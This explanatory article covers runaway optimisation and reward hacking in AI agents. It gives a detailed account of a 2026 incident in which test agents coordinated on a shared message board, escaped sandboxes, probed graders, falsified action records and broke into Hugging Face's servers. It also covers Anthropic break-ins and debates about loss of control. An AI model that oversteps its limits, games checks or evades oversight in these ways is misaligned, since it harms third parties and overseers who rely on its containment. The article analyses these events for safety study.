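# Runaway optimisation and unchecked capability growth in AI agents

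## What runaway optimisation means

Runaway optimisation occurs when a system keeps pursuing a goal past the point where doing so serves the people who set it, with growing side effects and no effective correction. The term applies mostly to AI agents, which are models that receive a goal and some tools (such as a web browser, a code editor or access to a company's database) and choose their own sequence of actions. The concern is that people rarely write down exactly what they want, and the difference can matter more as a system gets better at pursuing what they wrote.

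Researchers disagree a good deal about how much runaway optimisation will matter. They disagree partly over the evidence and partly because they use words like "goal" and "optimise" in different senses, so it helps to define these words with a small example.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would race well. The agent settled in an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went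 the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The true goal here (what the people who build or use an agent want) was a fast finish. The proxy (the measurable stand-in they train or tell the agent to increase) was the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, and the lagoon case is one of the best-known examples.

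The agent learned through reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour that earns reward more likely. Roughly, the agent plays the game, and the training algorithm adjusts its network so that the actions that came before it scored points become more frequent. The algorithm used only the points, not whether the agent finished the race, and circling earned more points than racing, so over many games circling replaced racing.

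Why circling paid better comes down to how the points worked. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, classes the targets as a shaping reward, a payment for steps along the way that makes a long task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means, roughly, that the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so that a closed circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners the targets grew back, and every closed circle paid again. So the agent had no fault that more training would have cured. With that proxy circling was the right answer, and a more capable agent would have circled better. (Capability means how hard a task a system can complete. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time.)

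Misalignment is the general term for a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and it can arise at two points. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the objective developers write is usually only a proxy for their intent, and that training never instils that objective perfectly because it relies on approximation and limited data. The boat example shows the gap between intent and objective. The gap between the objective and the trained network is harder to see from outside, because it concerns what the network has come to pursue, if it pursues anything.

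*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. By that standard, the training algorithm was the optimiser in the boat race, and the boat may only have been repeating learned behaviour. An agent that compares several plans before acting does some of the searching itself, so the pressure towards a high score continues after training ends.

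Oversight is the ability of people, or of tools they trust, to see what an agent does, judge it and correct it in time. The boat was easy to oversee because anyone watching the screen could see it burning and going round in circles, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this behaviour.

### Best-of-n selection

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for a high proxy score. Researchers measure it in training steps, reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model writes while working through a problem) or candidates tried, depending on the process. Counting candidates is the easiest to reason about. The simplest procedure that uses this measure is best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates from a model, scores each one with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising n increases the pressure without changing the model.

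Suppose that an untrained boat enters the lagoon circle by accident in one run out of 1,000, and that the circle outscores every ordinary race. A batch of n runs then has a 1 − 0.999^n chance of containing at least one circle, and selecting the highest-scoring run will always pick a circle if there is one. That chance is about 1% for n = 10, 10% for n = 100, 63% for n = 1,000, and more than 99% for n = 5,000. Drawing more runs is therefore enough to turn a rare accident into the normal output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that how readily best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it without selection and on the number of draws.

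There is also a formula for how far selection moves the output. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Between a model's ordinary outputs and its best-of-n outputs, the KL divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0 for n = 1, about 3.6 for n = 100 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The proxy doesn't appear in the formula at all. That makes n a convenient dial, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses it as one: at a given n, every proxy under comparison faces the same pressure. The experimenters drew 256 answers to each prompt and ranked them by proxy score. The answer in place i from the bottom wins a draw of n if the draw includes it and takes its other n − 1 answers from the i − 1 below it. The probability of that is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(256, n), where C(a, b)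 is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. A single batch of answers therefore yields the whole curve from n = 1 to n = 256.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality changes along such a curve, using reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person will prefer. One large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones trained on its verdicts served as proxies. As the researchers selected from more candidates, up to 60,000 in one experiment, the proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. They also found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so KL is a fair measure of pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

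Harder selection doesn't always do harm. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every candidate correctly, so selecting on it can't make things worse on average, however large n gets. Selection can also raise the proxy score without changing performance on the true goal. In a case from Wahi's own work, a rewritten prompt adopted vocabulary that an automated judge favoured, and one of the judge's pass rates rose from 23.1% to 80.0% while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Theorems about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target, are attempts to identify which proxies fail and when.

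### Bounded and unbounded goals

Goals can also be bounded or unbounded. An agent with a bounded goal tries to keep some level near a target, as a thermostat does with temperature, and fails if the level is too high or too low. An agent with an unbounded goal tries to get as much of something as possible. The boat's proxy was unbounded because another lap of the lagoon always raised the score. A reward for finishing within three minutes, for example, would have given the boat a point at which to stop.

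Living things keep many of their internal conditions within a range, and *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can do the same with numbers. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are small and by now old, so the results are not a forecast for current agents. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a level that also drifted at random. It earned one point per unit added, but lost ten points per unit of distance once the level left a band around the target. Both models largely succeeded with a single level, but with two independent levels they were prone to behave sensibly for a while and then drive one level up without limit. In the most extreme run that the paper prints, GPT-4o mini kept level A within a few units of its target of 100, but increased the amount it added to level B, mostly by five units at a time, until B was nearly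 11,000 above its own target. On step 99, the model earned 325 points by adding 325 units. If the formula for a single level carries over, it also lost about 110,000 points on that step because of the overshoot.

The model received those penalties in plain text, and the best-rewarded action was always the desired one, so the tasks left no room for gaming. A successful search for reward can therefore hardly explain the rise in level B. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may have been copying the pattern of its own recent moves, or falling back on a general assumption that more is better. They give no failure rates, and in some trials the models got through all 100 steps without trouble. Still, the runs show that describing a goal as bounded doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour.

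### Loops and runaways

In stories about cloud bills, the phrase "runaway agent" now tends to mean something more mundane. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security-response firm. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to other software) in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. According to *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a blog post from a company that runs its own agents, the agent was reconciling anomalies in a financial-services company's ledger when it came upon a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction.

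This resembles runaway optimisation in that an agent pursued its task long after doing so had stopped being useful, and the side effects piled up. However, the agent's search does not seem to have been making progress. A plain software loop repeats a failing step, the thousandth attempt is no better than the first, and the total damage is the damage from one attempt times the number of attempts. A hard limit on calls or spending, which Churchill recommends, stops it. In runaway optimisation, the proxy score keeps rising, and the search may find a way around a spending limit.

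A useful test is to imagine a more capable agent in the same position. A more capable accounting agent would probably have noticed that its fix wasn't working and asked a person for help, whereas a more capable boat would have gone round the lagoon faster.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of runaway optimisation is about as old as research on learning machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that such machines may develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers can follow. He imagined a machine for war games whose rules for victory don't match what the country really wants, and which wins on points at the cost of national survival. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good added growth in capability. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed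 people at every such task could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paperclip maximiser combines a badly chosen goal with enormous capability. Its only aim is to make paperclips, and it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or machines for making them. Bostrom offered it as an illustration and did not expect it to happen as described. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that the particular goal might hardly matter, because more resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. Systems will therefore tend to seek both unless their designers specifically counteract the tendency.

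### Four conditions

Most reward hacking never comes near any of this. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most examples in the literature are benign and that developers can typically repair the objective. Under the conditions of their formal argument simple or even random behaviour is safe, and the catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence in pursuit of a fixed goal. A runaway needs four things at once:

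1. A flawed goal. The proxy and the true goal come apart somewhere that the agent can reach, as they did in the lagoon.
2. Rising pressure. The search for a high score gets harder, through more candidates, longer training or a more capable model. As far as anyone has reported, the accounting agent only repeated itself.
3. Access to resources, such as money, computing power, accounts or permission to change things. The boat had a video game and nothing else. The accounting agent, by Churchill's account, could write directly to the company's billing databases. Whether agents will also go after resources that nobody gave them, as Omohundro argued, is a separate matter.
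4. Correction that is too weak or too late. OpenAI's researchers could have stopped the boat on any lap and lost nothing by waiting for the next one. For the accounting agent's owner, each quarter of an hour before somebody stepped in cost roughly $12,500.

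## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

All four conditions were present in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 700 of the agents taking the test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this; they were trying to pass the test. The break-in is the most thoroughly documented case of agents breaking into other people's systems for a test score, partly because the agents wrote down much of their reasoning as they went.

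The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The true goal was to measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, and the proxy was whether it retrieved the right string. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet, and intended the agents to work alone. But all the agents could install software packages from a shared internal server, and most of the problems arose through that server.

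### Precursors in May and June

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get out through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein database, deliberately left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Others found notes like this and added their own, using the server as a message board. They could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some of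 the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity brought the server down late on 4 July.

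This time the responders found an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the server's maker about the flaw. OpenAI then rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the July response did not know about the board, although the responders of 27 June had seen it eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

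### From a request for help to an attack

The new runs involved tens of thousands of agents. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Most of the agents that caused the trouble used an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of that training took place while the message board and the route to the internet were open, so wiping the server did not remove whatever the model had learned from them.

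The best account of the next few days is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded whatever the flaw produced. It had noticed traces of other agents on the package server, and it left them a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

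Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without attacking the software. OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted these flags, because it didn't check how the agents obtained them. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to expect a grader that would check the record of their actions and reject flags obtained the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool such a grader, and OpenAI confirms that this did not improve their scores.

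This case is odder than the boat race because the boat earned points on every lap, while the agents had nothing more to gain after the first night. They were optimising their own mistaken guess about the proxy.

The agents were fairly well organised. One with an unusually large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the target software with easier versions, and others tried to interfere with the grading or falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small, successful tests of falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, sometimes under heavy pressure from the others.

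The agents took an interest in Hugging Face because it might hold clues. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to return private data, and hundreds of others dropped their projects and joined in. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine. OpenAI estimates that the agents went from that first machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some only briefly.

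At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the resulting reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

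Meanwhile, agents had gone back to OpenAI's own research systems, where they eventually gained administrator access to a whole cluster. That activity set off the 19 July alert that led to their discovery. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model.

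### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI puts much of the blame on impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If that is right, OpenAI's models had already "solved" at least 70 tasks that have no intended solution, presumably by getting the flag some other way. Getting the flag would then have been an unreliable proxy for exploiting the intended flaw, even well before the attack on Hugging Face.

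The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI gave them varying amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow, and the share that took part in the message board rose with reasoning effort. Reasoning tokens are one measure of optimisation pressure, so this fits the idea that agents stray further from what they're allowed to do when they search harder. But an agent that works for days also has more chances to find a message board than one that stops after an hour, so the rise doesn't show whether the agents were more willing to take part or just had more opportunity.

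Training seems to have made the problem worse. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that produced the internal model and found tasks in which agents were rewarded for going out of bounds. One agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a mock social media site that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. Over one of the runs, agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

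The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a trend within a training run. OpenAI measured that trend afterwards, with monitors it had tuned to find this sort of behaviour, and says only that the rewards "may have contributed". A firmer test would be to retrain the model without those rewards and see whether the behaviour goes away.

The agents also lacked most of the protections that surround OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of Codex, the company's coding product. Changing only what surrounds the model had this very large effect, which suggests that ordinary customers were never close to seeing this behaviour.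 The result is less reassuring for very large runs, because 1% of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first way in.

### What the agents knew

The agents generally understood that they were out of bounds. METR checked a sample of transcripts and found no case in which an agent had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its job. One agent reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It took the post for authorisation.

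Agents sometimes observed ethical limits, and a few refused to join. When one proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. A third agent decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen credentials. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling the humans, and none that tried. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one.

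METR also had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in how the grader worked, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping their peers or the group (an agent could have several motives). This complicates OpenAI's first account (2026), which described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn, which one wouldn't expect from an agent that simply maximised its own score.

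### What the outside investigators could see

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators' remit excluded the events in training in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own account. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says it noted in the report any redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

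Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it was lying. The classification of motives depends more on the analysts' judgement than the number of messages on the board does, so it deserves less weight.

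### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins by Claude models, and the company found a fourth in August. In each case, the instructions described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the model didn't have to break out of anything. Each model worked alone.

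Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into an unrelated firm's application and stopped once it realised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

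Anthropic at first considered the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It revised this view in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript with the evidence edited. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to admit possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without what came before were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating,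 correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know how worrying the 30% is.

OpenAI's agents mostly admitted that they were out of bounds and carried on, whereas Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still within bounds. In both cases, the reasoning tended to favour continuing the task.

### A warning shot, or agents doing as they were told?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It believes that, without proper safeguards, agents are now capable enough to get past technical barriers, work together in unapproved ways and do dangerous things without human direction. In response, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Yet in the technical report it published on the same day, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a combination of impossible tasks,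 persistence and messages between agents. That description seems too generous, because OpenAI's own timeline shows all three in its training runs by mid-May.

Others think the drama is misplaced. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* cites experts who say the models were pursuing the goal people had given them, in ways nobody had anticipated. On this view, the fault lay with the test and the security around it. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper told Scientific American that the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research said a company building such systems has to be able to contain them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* disagreed, complaining that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

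The sceptics are right that the attack grew out of the assigned test. METR traced most of the agents' projects back to the goal of passing it, and the main exception was their willingness to help one another. But the agents broke the instructions on how to pass, which told them to use one specific flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. They discussed that rule at length while looking for ways round it. Runaway optimisation also does not require an agent to have a goal of its own, since the boat in the lagoon was pursuing exactly what its designers rewarded.

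The practical disagreement is over how to prevent a repeat. If the test was mainly at fault, solvable tasks, tighter isolation and someone watching the logs should largely prevent one. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was secure, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. More capable agents will presumably find more such flaws.

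## Three views of the danger

How worrying the attack on Hugging Face is depends mostly on what more capable agents would do in the same position. Hardly anyone disputes the basic behaviour, which is that agents sometimes complete a task in a way nobody wanted. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) lists the attack as an example, alongside two smaller ones from the same year. One agent ran into a problem during a routine job and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

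Some researchers expect humans to permanently lose control of AI agents once the agents can outthink them. Others expect accidents, some serious, that engineers and institutions can contain. A third group worries less about agents that break the rules than about the many that do roughly as they're told, because people may hand them so many decisions that nobody can take control back.

### Runaway by default

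The bluntest version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. If any group builds one with anything like today's techniques, they write in a passage that Lawfare quotes, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio are less sure of the outcome, but they fear much the same sequence of events. The argument runs roughly as follows:

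1. AI systems will come to outperform people at the tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. Developers train these systems without knowing how to choose what the systems end up pursuing.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid correction, and few of the possible goals leave room for people.
4. People can't correct a system that beats them at strategy and works against correction.
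5. Competition will lead somebody to build such a system, and give it wide access, before anyone solves the problem in premise 2.

Therefore, by default, people lose control of such systems for good.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the worry into premises. The first, a version of premise 1, is that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build systems that outperform the best humans at such tasks and that also make and carry out plans. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nothing in physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones. Airplanes and nuclear weapons also seemed out of reach until people built them.

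Premise 2 is the book's central claim. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted" because engineers set up billions of numbers and a procedure for adjusting them, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Engineers can't tell from the numbers what the system will want, much as a biologist can't tell from someone's genome whether that person is kind. They conclude that the preferences of a mature superintelligence would be practically impossible to predict and very unlikely to match ours, however its developers trained it. This goes well beyond the boat race, because if they are right, even a perfect reward wouldn't guarantee that the system ends up with the intended goal.

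Nor does the argument need the system to be hostile, and Bostrom's paperclip maximiser isn't. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, a podcast, Soares says that an AI's attempt to escape from a lab can seem "kind of cute" at the moment, because the AI isn't close to succeeding. The worry is what the same odd drives would do in something far smarter. (Whether real agents seek resources whatever their goals is a question with its own theorems and experiments.)

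Premise 4 separates the argument from ordinary engineering, in which people build something, watch it fail and build a better one. That method works only if someone can try again after the failure. Russell asks, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" On premise 5, Bengio and his fellow deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2024 that organisations may have to deploy AI widely and cut back on expensive human checks, "or risk being outcompeted." Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* quotes and disputes the passage.

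People who hold this view predict surprisingly little about the next few years. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents loss of control as the one easy prediction in a field where even the near future is hard to imagine. That forecast concerns the eventual outcome and has no timetable. In the near term, the view implies that break-outs should become more skilful as agents do, and that developers will suppress particular bad behaviours without removing their causes. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and says that his company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

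It is hard to say what would count as evidence against this view. Good behaviour from today's models counts for little, because a misaligned system that could plan strategically would also behave well while it was weak. Better evidence would be a method that could identify a network's goals from its internals, if it found the intended goals and kept finding them as models grew. A long plateau in capability would weaken premise 1. The most direct test would be to give agents that beat people at strategy real chances to escape over several years, and see whether they take them. Anyone who accepts the argument would refuse to run that test, so sceptics complain, with some justification, that the view's largest claim is also the hardest to refute.

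People who hold this view see the incidents of 2026 as early confirmation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat, acquired resources and internet access, and looked into their own mortality. They repeat the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" that rose, got wiped out and started again over the summer. They also stress that OpenAI's first disclosure was late and incomplete. Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026), he warned that something similar could easily happen in financial markets.

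The incidents support some of the premises better than others. Russell's own explanation is that OpenAI asked the agents to do well in an exam, so they stole from another company. In that account the agents skilfully pursued a flawed goal they had been given, which is weak evidence on whether training instils goals that nobody chose. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took some comfort from this in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, written in July. He pointed out that the system was following instructions and hadn't made up its own goal, although he expected more incidents of the same type. Some agents were willing to ruin their own runs for the sake of the others, which fits premise 2 better. But OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents, so even that trait has a fairly ordinary origin.

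Counts of incidents are even weaker evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up about 8% from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But people were using more agents by August and journalists were looking harder for incidents, so the rate per agent may well have fallen.

### Accidents that people can contain

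The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attack this argument at the step from capability to power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, doesn't treat AI as trivial, since electricity and the internet are "normal" in their sense too. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their case comes to this:

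1. Capability is not power. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and people can limit how much of it a capable system gets.
2. Organisations hand over important decisions slowly, and only to systems that have done well with less important ones.
3. In most fields that matter, AI on its own won't be much better than people working with AI, so people will remain able to supervise it.
4. Engineers already have many ways to restrict, monitor and stop automated systems, and they will invent more.
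5. Badly controlled AI is bad business, and regulation can make companies pay for harms that the market lets them ignore.

Therefore failures will be accidents that people can contain and learn from, and a catastrophe caused by misalignment remains speculative.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain from capability to power to loss of control. They say that people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step. In their account, these people assume that a sufficiently capable system will get power, so they try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so evidence of rapid progress doesn't by itself refute their view.

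Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate premise 2 with a smaller version of the paperclip maximiser. Somebody tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot takes this literally, ignoring traffic laws or stealing the paperclips. Its owners shut it down and redesign it, so it never gets to make an important decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the boat race. They think that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real settings.

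They expect slow adoption because earlier technologies took time to spread and pay off. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because the gains came only after factories changed their layout and working practices. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

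Premise 3 leads to the essay's boldest predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where a human can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events, because those events depend too much on chance. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

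The controls in premise 4 lie between two extremes, trusting the model's own values and having a person approve every action. If a person must approve everything, either they start approving actions without checking them or the product loses to a less careful rival. The controls are monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions and "least privilege", the security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. The Understanding AI article takes the same position in reply to Bengio and Hinton. It argues that agents can do routine work while people make the strategic decisions, so organisations don't have to choose between handing over control and being beaten by those who do.

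Narayanan and Kapoor support premise 5 with the example of self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently. Crashes are easy to trace to a car, but researchers still argue about how recommendation algorithms affect society, and regulators have been slow to act. The premise is therefore stronger for sudden, visible harms than for slow, diffuse ones.

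Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could resolve the uncertainty and might show that the risk is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or one, and further measurements resolved it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such risks with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle the odds. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting aside a category of risks in this way. It also rejects the claims that control can suffice without alignment and that advanced AI will spread slowly. The objection to the category seems right as far as it goes, because an asteroid with a 2% chance of impact is worth preparing for until somebody has done the measurements.

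AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein also expects accidents, but for a different reason. He suspects that more capable systems fail in less consistent ways, so their failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The "Hot Mess" experiments were an attempt to measure this. His reasoning doesn't assume that institutions are careful, so it could be right even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about companies.

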